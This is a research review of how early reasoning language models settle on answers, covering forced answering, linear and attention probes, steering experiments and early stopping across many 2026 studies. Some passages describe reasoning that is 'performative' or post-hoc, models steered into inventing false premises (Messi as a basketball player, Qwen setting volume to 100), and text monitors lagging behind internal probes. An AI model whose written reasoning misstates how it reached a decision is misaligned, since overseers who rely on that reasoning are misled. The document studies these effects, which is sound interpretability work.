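| Even or odd, reworded prompt | Token 54 | 19.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" | Token 41 | 17.2 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Comparing two sums | Token 37 | 31.1 | 36 (correct answers only) | 13.7 |

In the main experiment, the model committed in every run of the even-or-odd tasks and in 97% of the comparisons. It got 84% of the comparisons right. When it committed to a wrong verdict, the mean lead was shorter (about 19 tokens, compared with 32.9 for correct verdicts) and its preference switched sides more often (5.5 times on average, compared with 0.7).

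### What the size of the lead means

The commitment time has to come before the answer onset, so every run that counts as committed has a lead of at least one token. Zhang and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals for the mean lead exclude zero, which this minimum guarantees. Nearly every run will also count as committed. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so just before it writes "yes", the log-odds should favour "yes", usually by a wide margin. Only the size of the lead and the share of runs that commit are informative.

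The median lead on the even-or-odd tasks is about ten tokens, much smaller than the mean. In the example above, the word "yes" comes roughly ten tokens after the total of 34, so the preference may often have settled just as the model finished writing the total, whose last digit determines the answer. The leads of about four tokens in the stricter version are even weaker evidence of early commitment. If the template was similar, the model had already written "parity = even" by the time its preference settled, and the program didn't count that line as an answer.

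The comparison task gives better evidence of early commitment. On average, the preference settled five or six tokens into the response, before the model could have written out both sums. One can often tell at a glance which pair of numbers has the larger sum, so the model may have mostly settled the question while reading the prompt.

Under greedy decoding, letting the model continue from an earlier token cannot show whether it had already settled on its verdict by then. The same text always leads to the same next token, so the model repeats its original output and reaches the same verdict. The verdict would look settled from the first token even if the model had not begun to work it out.

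Random sampling makes this test informative. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) defines the stability of a partial chain of thought as the share of $N$ sampled continuations that end in the original answer $y$:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[y^{(n)} = y\right]$$

This method works without answer phrases or interruption, but each reading requires generating $N$ complete continuations. Correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones in these experiments, which suggests that a model can settle on a wrong answer early.

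### A bound that the model crosses at the start

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the log-odds as an online decision bound, stopping at the first token where the log-odds was at least 2 in either direction and the last three readings (or all of them, if there were fewer) agreed on the answer. On the even-or-odd tasks, the answer at that point matched the eventual verdict only 51–52% of the time, about chance.

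The rule failed because it stopped almost immediately. In the standard version, it stopped an average of 42.9 tokens before the verdict, which came at token 43.1. The log-odds, which is the starting point in the drift-diffusion model, was therefore already past the bound when the model started writing, and its direction had little to do with the sum. One likely reason is that the model is biased toward the wording of one of the two phrases, whatever the numbers are. On the comparison task, the same rule was right 95% of the time.

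Rules that the researchers tuned on other runs of the same task did much better, matching the verdict in 90–100% of 19 to 29 test runs. But each rule had a minimum stopping point between 35% and 75% of the way through the response. Much of their success may come from being tuned to where in the template the answer usually becomes clear.

The log-odds might measure little more than progress through the template. To check this, the researchers compressed the model's hidden state into two sets of eight numbers, training one to predict the log-odds and the other to predict the position in the template. On the standard task, the answer set had a correlation of 0.94 with the log-odds, and the position set 0.72. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the training labels. So the state contains information about the answer beyond its position in the template, although the position set still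 predicts the log-odds fairly well.

The form of this information varies between prompts. A linear readout of the hidden state predicted the log-odds with a correlation of about 0.95 when the researchers trained and tested it on the same version of the task. The correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44 when they trained it on the other even-or-odd versions and tested it on the reworded prompt. They also tried to change the answer by pushing the state at layer 24 in the direction that the readout associated with one verdict. The strongest push moved the log-odds by only 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.6. It changed the favoured answer in 1.6% of states and none of the verdicts the model went on to write, so a direction that predicts the model's preference does not necessarily control it.

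### Asking for an answer after every sentence

Scoring fixed phrases works only when we can list the possible answers in advance, which is impractical for most maths problems. Scalena and colleagues used forced answering instead, on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B:

1. Let the model reason in full and record its final answer.
2. Cut the reasoning after each sentence, close the thinking section, and add the words "Therefore, the final answer is" with the opening of an answer box.
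3. Let the model fill in the box, and check whether the result is equivalent to its final answer. (For maths, software does this, so that 3/2 and 1.5 count as the same.)
4. Record the model's confidence, which is the probability of the first token in the box.

If $p_i$ is the confidence after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

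The paper describes confidence in two ways. The main text uses the probability of whichever first token is most likely, while an appendix uses the probability of the first token of the final answer. With the main text's version, the largest gain in confidence could mark a wrong guess that the model later drops. Neither version can distinguish answers that begin with the same token, such as 49 and 420 in Qwen3-14B. The researchers discarded runs where this happened, about 9% of all runs but 57% of gemma's runs on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems.

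For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, another set of maths problems, the largest gain in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. A steady rise in log-odds can look like a jump in probability, but to produce that ratio it would have to add at least 3.4 to the log-odds with each sentence, enough to take the model from 1% to 99% confidence in about three sentences. So whether the evidence built up gradually or arrived in a jump, most of the change in these runs happened within a few sentences, and perhaps in just one.

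The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. It came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for gemma and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Some runs went straight from no clear answer to the final one, while others passed through confident wrong guesses. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's runs with such guesses were about 690 tokens long, compared with about 310 for runs without them. Separate runs on the same question tended to produce the same wrong guesses.

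Another option is to place commitment at the last change in the forced answer, but a brief flip can then move the commitment point a long way. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports about three such flips per run on multiple-choice and numerical questions, each lasting no more than three sentences. To avoid this problem, the researchers accept a new answer only once it has held for a set number of consecutive sentences. This also works while the model is still generating, with a short delay.

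### Questions that the model can answer without reasoning

Scalena and colleagues excluded every run where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and kept only runs where the full reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. These filters make sense in a study of what reasoning contributes, but they guarantee a substantial rise in confidence. They also remove many of the runs in which the model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

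Reasoning may make no difference to the answer on many questions. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed during the reasoning on only 32% of questions. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the forced answer at every point matched the one the model gave without reasoning. *Settle* (2026), which covers all 500 problems in MATH-500, reports that in 85–88% of runs with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the forced answer became correct early, typically about a fifth of the way through, and stayed correct. The boundary positions from Scalena and colleagues apply only to questions where reasoning made a difference, so an average over all questions would probably be earlier.

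### Whether the question creates the answer

A model forced to answer early will give an answer even if it has not yet reached a conclusion. In one example from *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026), a model forced to answer every 64 tokens gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row and later arrived at the correct answer, 46.

They tested how much the forced answer depends on wording by adding two different answer requests to the same partial reasoning. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither wording was noticeably more accurate overall, so the disagreement was not due to one request being badly written. If the model had already settled on an answer, right or wrong, we would expect both requests to produce it.

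Mo and colleagues also examined 134 cases in which several forced answers agreed on a wrong result. Two people read each case and judged that the model had settled on the mistake in only 25% of them. They judged that it had not yet reached a conclusion in 57%, and attributed the other 19% to the format of the request.

The commitment boundary may be less vulnerable to this problem because it depends on a jump in confidence, not on repeated answers. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 rules that stop the model once enough forced answers agree. None met any of the three standards they had set in advance, the strictest of which required saving at least 10% of tokens while losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy. A method called DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break in the reasoning, saved 28% of tokens and lost only 0.3 points. Confidence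 therefore seems a much better sign of commitment than agreement. Still, Scalena and colleagues used the same request for all their tasks, and we don't know how far the boundary would move with a different one.

### Comparing damage before and after the boundary

When Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in the reasoning, changes before the boundary did much more damage than changes after it. However, the two conditions differ in more than the position of the changes.

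When the researchers altered the later numbers, the model could still read the whole chain of thought, including the unaltered first part. When they altered the earlier numbers, they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text in which it might have repeated a calculation or corrected an error. A fairer test would alter the earlier numbers and leave the rest in place.

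The answer itself may also be among the altered numbers. If the text before the boundary states the answer once and the model simply copies it, altering 20% of the numbers would change the answer in 20% of runs, about half of the 39% that the researchers observed. In the other condition, this first statement of the answer would always remain unchanged.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how strong this copying can be. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B school maths problems with worked solutions and introduced errors into the last third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line first. The effect was much weaker in larger models. When a correct solution ended with a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters usually repeated the wrong answer, while one with 32 billion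 did so only about 1% of the time. Copying may therefore matter less for gpt-oss-20b, but the corruption test does not rule it out.

### The first arrival of the answer

Scalena and colleagues measure confidence only at the end of each sentence, which raises a more basic doubt about the boundary. If a sentence reads "So n = 70", the model's confidence in 70 will probably jump because the answer is now in the text. The largest jump would then mark where the model first stated its answer, and the lead would be zero.

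*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) defines the first arrival of an answer as the earliest point at which the written reasoning has derived it. The paper uses a second language model to find the passage and then verify that it contains the answer, because a text search could match a number like 42 that turns up by chance in an earlier calculation, or miss a formula written in a different form. This two-step method worked for about 75% of Qwen3-8B's runs, and less often for long ones. In 29 of 30 runs checked by hand, the passage followed a real derivation.

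Averaged over 3,200 runs, the confidence of the model's next-token predictions shifted sharply around the first arrival, the point where the reasoning first derives the answer. Nagle and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at many different places and made the model answer. The accuracy of these forced answers stopped improving at about the first arrival, as we would expect if the commitment boundary and the first arrival were often the same event.

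Lorup found that more than half of Qwen3.5-9B's thinking came after the last change in its forced answer, which looks like a much longer lead. Lorup then searched the text for explicit statements such as "the answer is" or a boxed result. Across the models and problem sets, only 5–11% of the thinking came after the first such statement that was not followed by a different answer. But if a model writes "n = 70" halfway through and "the answer is 70" at the end, this search would find only the second statement.

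To settle the matter, researchers would have to locate the boundary and the first arrival in the same runs and measure the distance between them. They could also measure the model's confidence at every token of the boundary sentence. If confidence rises before the model writes the number, the model settled on it before stating it, though perhaps by only a few tokens.

### Stopping at the boundary

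Forcing an answer after every sentence to find the boundary would cancel out much of the saving from stopping early. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe to recognise the boundary from the model's hidden state. After each sentence, the probe predicts whether the model has no clear answer, a confident guess that it will later drop, or its final answer. It doesn't predict the answer itself. The model stops once the probe predicts "final answer" twice in a row.

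The researchers trained the probes on MATH-500, and the table shows the results on other problems from the same set.

| Model | Boundary detected | Stopped too early | Exact sentence | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 27% | 35% |
| gemma-4-26B | 62% | 16% | 15% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 4% | 48% |

The paper describes a detection as a signal within two sentences after the boundary, but the criterion actually used may have been looser. In nearly every row of its detailed results, the detected, early and missed runs add up to about 100%, so almost no runs are left to count as late. Yet the median delay was between 9% and 30%, apparently as a share of the whole reasoning. The probes can therefore usually detect that the boundary has passed, but they are much less reliable at locating it.

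This often works well enough to save computation. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of its original accuracy and used 39% fewer tokens when it stopped at the first "final answer" signal. When it waited for five signals in a row, it kept 98% and used 26% fewer. The same probe worked less well on logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and token use fell by only 6%.

TERMINATOR saves a similar amount of reasoning by detecting when the final answer first appears. Nagle and colleagues trained a small network to predict, at every token, whether the answer has already appeared in the reasoning, and they stop the model when most of the last ten predictions are positive. This shortened the reasoning by 14–55% on average across four benchmarks. Since stopping after the model has written its answer can save this much, the savings from stopping at the commitment boundary are not evidence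 that the model settled on its answer before writing it.

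## Training probes to find the answer before it is written

The probe that Scalena and colleagues used for early stopping could detect that a model had settled on an answer, but not which one. Most researchers who train probes want them to predict the answer itself. Unlike forced answering, a probe adds nothing to the model's text, and researchers can apply it thousands of tokens before the model writes its answer. But a probe learns from examples, so it may learn to predict the answer from something other than the model's own preference.

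### How to train an answer probe

Suppose we want to know how early we can decode a model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

1. Let the model answer a few thousand questions in full and save the responses.
2. Label each response with the option the model finally chose, right or wrong. Labelling with the correct answers would train the probe to find what the model knows, which may differ from what it is going to write.
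3. Run each finished response through the model once more and save the residual stream at the chosen layers and positions. Later tokens cannot affect earlier states, so these are the same states the model had while it was writing.
4. Split the data by question, so that all responses to a question are either in the training set or in the test set. Otherwise the probe can recognise a question and recall its usual answer.
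5. Train a separate probe for each layer. Choosing the best layer by its test results, which is common, makes the probe look slightly better than it is.
6. Compare the results with what one could predict without access to the model's state.

The last step is to compare the probe with several baselines. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. But if the model answers "yes" to 80% of questions, always predicting "yes" is right 80% of the time, so the probe has to beat that. AUROC avoids this problem, because a constant prediction scores 0.5. The most demanding baseline is a classifier or second language model that predicts the model's answer from the same text. The model's state at the end of a question contains a lot of information about the question, so on an easy question the probe may be able to predict the answer even if the model hasn't chosen it yet.

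### Linear and attention probes

A linear probe multiplies a single state vector $h$ by a matrix of trained weights and converts the result into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

It sees only what the model has stored at that one token. An attention probe reads the states of all the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_N$. It scores each one against a trained vector $q$, converts the scores into weights, and applies a linear probe to the weighted average:

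$$w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W \sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

If three tokens score 0, 0 and 3, their weights are about 5%, 5% and 91%, so the probe mostly reads the third.

Boppana and colleagues compared attention probes with linear probes on DeepSeek-R1. They trained each probe on responses cut off at random points, then tested it at every position. On average, the attention probe predicted R1's final answer correctly 88% of the time and the linear probe 32%. The model apparently doesn't keep its answer in the same readable form at every token. Linear probes do much better when they always read the same token, such as the last one in the prompt.

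The attention probe's readings are harder to interpret because it draws on earlier states as well as the latest one. A confident reading at step 40 might come entirely from a state at step 3, so it does not show that the latest state still favours that answer. The probe could also combine clues from several tokens that the model has not yet combined.

### Reading the answer at the end of the prompt

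Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, placed a linear probe at the last token before the reasoning, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes/no tasks. These models can write out reasoning when asked, but their developers had not trained them specifically as reasoning models. The researchers averaged the states that led to "yes" and those that led to "no", and used the difference between the averages as the probe:

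$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more a new state's direction resembles $w$, the closer the probe rates it to "yes". Option A was sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", so the probe had to predict the answer rather than the letter.

The ranges in the table cover the five models, and the accuracy gain is the average difference between answering with and without reasoning. For the last column, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in 50 correct responses per model and task.

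| Task | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers that changed without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence anachronistic? | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 2–14% |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 0 points | 0–2% |
| Is a sentence about sports plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 10–52% |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 0–20% |

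On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model had written a word. Even so, the models changed 52–78% of their answers on anachronisms when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a version that argued for the opposite answer.

The researchers also tested whether the probe's direction influences the answer. They added a multiple of $w$ to the model's state at every token it generated, a method called steering. For every model and task, this changed more answers than adding a random vector of the same size. In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was plausible. After steering towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

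Cox and colleagues used a language model to classify a random sample of 200 steered responses. It classified 54% as having false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, about 24% as having false premises that supported the conclusion, and 20% as having true premises that did not support it. Many of the changed answers may therefore come from reasoning that had broken down, although Cox and colleagues see the invented premises as a sign that the model is still reasoning competently towards a different conclusion.

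The steering also continued while the model was writing its final answer, so it may have directly made the word "yes" more likely, without changing an earlier decision. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help separate the two effects.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. A linear probe predicted this decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUROC was lower about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose close to 1 by the end.

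The probe made the same prediction before the reasoning as at the end in over 80% of cases. On one benchmark, a tool was the right choice for about 57% of the questions, so always predicting a tool might have matched the probe's final prediction a little over half the time. The early signal is therefore informative, but the decision may have changed during the reasoning in up to a fifth of cases.

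At the strongest setting, steering towards or away from a tool call changed 11–79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the model was steered. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true/false task changed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it reasoned that the user might want the volume control and set the volume to 100.

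Such justifications were common. When steering made Qwen call a tool on one benchmark, two language models that compared the responses gave matching descriptions in 58 cases. In 53 of these, Qwen relied on invented facts or intentions in its steered reasoning. In the other five, it mentioned a reason not to call the tool and then dismissed it.

Steering changed fewer of Qwen's decisions when the researchers turned reasoning off (18–29%, compared with 26–62%). If the direction represented only a finished decision, turning reasoning off should make little difference. Steering may work partly by changing what the model writes, which then affects the decision. The gap could also arise because reasoning gives the researchers many more tokens to steer.

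### Walking to the car wash

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a single question. A user wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is the only sensible answer, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, and a longer reasoning budget hardly helped.

For this question, Jo used an activation oracle instead of training a probe. The oracle is a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about another model's states. Jo gave it Qwen's state from just before Qwen wrote its recommendation and asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive. The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% of the time for states from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic. At the very start of the response, it answered "walk" for 6 of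 the 16 responses that went on to recommend walking.

The oracle also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that were about to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that reasoning occasionally overrides it late. If so, the override in these five cases would have to come in the last few tokens before the recommendation. The oracle could instead be picking up an association between short distances and walking. Either way, its answers did not distinguish responses that would recommend walking from those that would recommend driving, so they don't show when the model settled on a recommendation. A better baseline would use similar questions to which the model answers "drive".

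The result also depends on the question. Jo tested the oracle on 16 states taken from the words in which Qwen recommended walking. It answered correctly 11 times when asked to choose between walking and driving, but only twice when asked what answer Qwen was going to give.

### Forecasts and the news behind them

A probe can predict whether a model's answer will be correct without identifying the answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts news events. The model reads a question and some articles, then writes its reasoning, a short answer and the probability that the answer is correct.

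Probes that read states at the end of the prompt predicted whether the forecast would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.76. A probe that read states from late in the reasoning did no better, and neither did the model's stated probability. But the late probe was better calibrated than the model: its probabilities differed from the actual success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.3 for the model's own. Where the model's stated probabilities averaged 93%, its forecasts were right only 70% of the time. The best probe for this purpose measured which features of the states tend to rise and fall together across the text. Attention probes ranked forecasts about as well but were overconfident.

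These probes mostly show that one can recognise a difficult question early. The paper's claim that forecasts are "largely fixed before reasoning" comes from a test in which Sarfati and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter version of the model an empty thinking section and made it answer at once. Its answer matched the one it gave most often with full reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from another news source.

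To interpret the 67%, we would need to know how often two fully reasoned answers agree. In the smaller model, between 30% and 66% of reasoned answers matched the most common one for the question, depending on how random the sampling was. If the larger model is similar, a forced answer may be about as representative as another full run, and the remaining mismatches are not good evidence that reasoning changed the forecast. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the most likely answer after reasoning was the same wrong one 72% of the time and the correct one only 4%.

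The researchers had the model answer immediately when its forced answer was concentrated on one option, and reason otherwise. This reduced token use by 30–47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

Removing a single article from the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt changed its stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 tests. In 107 of those 460, the written reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs. A correctness probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107 tests. The model's internal state can therefore show an article's influence that a comparison of the reasoning texts would miss.

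### Comparing a probe, a forced answer and a reader

Boppana and colleagues used the attention probe, forced answering, and a monitor at the same points in the reasoning of R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and predicted which option the model would choose, or replied "N/A" if the text did not yet indicate one. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

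On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, while the monitor took much longer to reach similar accuracy. On GPQA, all three methods began with low accuracy for R1 and improved gradually. The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. They measured this by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy changed during the reasoning. A value near zero means the monitor improved about as fast as the method it was compared with.

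| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for R1 but weaker for gpt-oss, whose value on GPQA was still about half that on MMLU. Because the measure compares slopes, it would also be zero if the probe stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount.

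The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU, which could have made them less accurate on GPQA. But forced answering, which needs no training, showed the same contrast, so the probes' training data probably isn't the main reason for it.

The monitor's instructions account for some of the early gap. The researchers told it not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" when in doubt, and an "N/A" counts as a miss. On an easy question, a capable reader could often predict R1's choice by answering it themselves. The gap therefore shows that R1's text had not yet indicated a preference, but not that the probe detected anything an outsider couldn't have worked out from the question.

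Boppana and colleagues also looked for inflection points, where the model backtracks, has a sudden realisation or reconsiders. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe assigned a probability of at least 90% to R1's final answer from the first step to the last. These responses had 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. By these rates, inflection points were still about half as common in the confident responses as in the rest, although the paper's abstract describes them as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading.

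Within a response, the timing of R1's reconsiderations was not consistently related to shifts in the probe's reading. On MMLU questions, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times. On GPQA, there was no such pattern, and the results changed considerably with the number of steps and the size of shift that the researchers chose.

The probe can also end the reasoning early by supplying the answer itself once it is confident enough. The paper reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. For R1, the savings depend on the confidence threshold. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of tokens, and stopping at 80% on GPQA saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. The method works only when the possible answers are known in advance, because the probe has to choose among them.

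### Arithmetic that models do as they write

In the studies described so far, the model could often answer without reasoning. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that normally take several steps, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Following examples in the prompt, the model copies the equations, writes "B = 5", substitutes this into the first equation and ends with "A = 6". Every problem of a given type has the same layout, so the researchers could train a separate linear probe for each variable at every token and layer. They counted a value as computed once a probe predicted it with more than 90% accuracy.

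In Qwen2.5-7B, probes placed before the reasoning predicted B correctly 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9% of the time. Several other models had nearly the same figure for A, which suggests that the probes were just predicting the most common digit. Both values became fully decodable during the reasoning, but only in the equations that stated them and only a few tokens before the model wrote the digit. The other eight models followed the same pattern. The even-or-odd tasks of Zhang and colleagues also showed a lead of only a few tokens.

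An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), concluded instead that models solve single-step problems in advance, because its probes predicted B before the reasoning with 99.7% accuracy. The later version made sure that no sum, such as 2 + 3, appeared in both the training and test sets. The earlier version describes no such separation. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two digits have a one-digit result, so 10,000 training problems would include each of them about 90 times. A probe could learn that "2 + 3" goes with 5 even if the model had not yet added the numbers.

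The probe's 50.5% accuracy on the stricter test is still far above guessing, so Qwen's state probably contained some information about the sum, in a form that only partly carried over to sums the probe had not seen.

Both versions also tested whether the model's states affect its answer by replacing some of them with states from a problem that had a different answer. In the later version, replacing states in the reasoning often changed the final answer, while replacing states in the problem had little effect. However, the researchers kept the written reasoning fixed, so changing the problem's states could not affect the answer by changing what the model wrote. In the earlier version, Kudo and colleagues replaced the states at the end of "B = 2 + 3" and found that the answer always changed to match when Qwen wrote its own reasoning, but never did when they kept the original reasoning. This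 means the problem's states determine the answer through the text the model writes.

### Why the results differ

Kudo and colleagues point out that most of the questions Cox and colleagues used require only factual knowledge or common sense, and that the probes did worst on logic, which is the closest to arithmetic. The type of task seems to explain the probes' performance better than how much reasoning improves accuracy. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions as on logic, yet the probes were much better on sports. On logic, the model that gained the most from reasoning, Gemma 2 9B (24 percentage points), also had the most predictable answers. A sports question often depends on a single association, such as which sport an athlete plays, while a logic question requires combining several statements.

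Probe accuracy also depends on the response format shown in the prompt. When Kudo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B examples that went straight to the answer, it solved 78% of the two-step problems without writing any steps, and the accuracy of probes for A before the answer rose from 17.9% to 40.8%. Qwen can therefore do much of this arithmetic internally, and may delay it when it is going to write out the steps.

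In Boppana and colleagues' tests on MMLU, average probe accuracy rose with model size, from 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of R1 to 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for R1 itself. Larger models can probably answer more of the questions correctly at the start, but unstable training may also account for part of the trend, since most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter version failed.

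Training a model to reason may weaken its early preference for an answer. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, the probes were considerably less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. But training to reason doesn't always remove early preferences, since Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the same model's tool use well before it started reasoning.

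A poor result may also reflect the probe's limitations. On the logic questions, at least 80% of each model's correct answers stayed the same when Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning, so the models could often reach those answers without it. The probe still predicted the final answers poorly. It may have been too simple to find the answer, or the models may have worked out the answer in the few tokens between the probe's position and the forced answer.

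The studies also set different standards for success. An AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of about 82% if the probe's scores for "yes" and "no" are normally distributed with equal spread and both answers are equally common. Under the same assumptions, even Gemma 2 9B's AUROC of 0.956 on the sports questions corresponds to about 89%, just short of the 90% standard that Kudo and colleagues used for arithmetic.

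## Checking that the readout measures a decision

A probe can predict a model's answer correctly without detecting a decision, because it may only be detecting the name the model is about to write. To separate these two possibilities, Han and colleagues designed a test called emission-controlled dual-target probing, where "emission" means writing a word.

### Two probes at the same token

The main test uses DecisionDepth, a collection of synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so the wording doesn't reveal the answer. The researchers had Qwen3.5-4B write out its reasoning on 1,040 puzzles and kept the 98.7% of runs that ended in the right answer. Of these, they used the 353 in which the model named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. At the token just before that wrong name, they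 trained one probe to predict the name and another of the same design to predict the final answer.

The two probes have different chance levels. With $K$ candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right $1/K$ of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate in this test, so a probe that had only learned to rule out the right answer would score $1/(K-1)$. With five candidates, these levels are 20% and 25%. The emission gap compares how far each probe gets above its own chance level, averaged over the puzzles:

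$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left[\text{acc}_{\text{next name}} - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{acc}_{\text{final answer}} - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 \approx 0.70$$

The probe could therefore predict the next name almost perfectly, but its performance on the final answer was only 1.7 standard errors above chance, short of the three the researchers had decided beforehand to require. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 0.58 on 308 puzzles. Qwen3.5-4B had a gap of 0.51 on a public set of logic puzzles. This second result is weaker evidence because only 61 runs named a wrong candidate first, so the researchers used a larger set in which the answer may already have appeared in the text.

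These probes read the last layer, where we expect the state to mostly represent the next word. But the results were nearly the same at layers 20, 24 and 28, and at layer 16 neither probe did better than chance.

Han and colleagues also measured how well a probe could read the final answer at different distances from the point where the model's conclusion first names it:

| Position | Accuracy for the final answer |
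|---|---|
| 16 tokens before the name | 18% (about chance) |
| 4 tokens before | 39% |
| 1 token before | 86% |
| 2 tokens after | 39% |

The sharp fall from 86% two tokens later suggests that the probe was mostly reading the word the model was about to write, because a settled preference should still be there at that point. The 86% alone therefore doesn't show that the model had settled on its answer.

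### Could the probe have missed the answer?

A low score may only mean that the probe is too weak. To check this, Han and colleagues added the vector for the right candidate answer to each state and retrained the probe. It then found the answer 97.5% of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at about a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% without the added vector. So if Qwen's states contained the final answer in this form, the signal was probably very faint. They could still have contained it in another form that the probe would miss.

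There are signs of a faint signal. When the researchers included runs where the right answer had already appeared, the final-answer probe scored 23.2% across 883 positions, against a chance level of 18.7%. This passed their threshold. The margin over chance was similar in the smaller set (3.5 points, compared with 4.5), so that set may have had too few puzzles to confirm the signal.

They also tried larger probes on the states from before the reasoning, with up to 6.3 million parameters instead of about 20,000. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new puzzles never exceeded 19.3%, close to the chance level of 17.6%, so the extra parameters only helped the probes memorise the training puzzles. This test did not cover the states just before a name, where a larger probe might do better.

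### Baselines for a successful probe

Powerful probes can memorise labels, so Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels. They call the difference between the two probes' accuracies selectivity. A large difference suggests that the states contain the information, because a probe can only learn random labels by memorising them.

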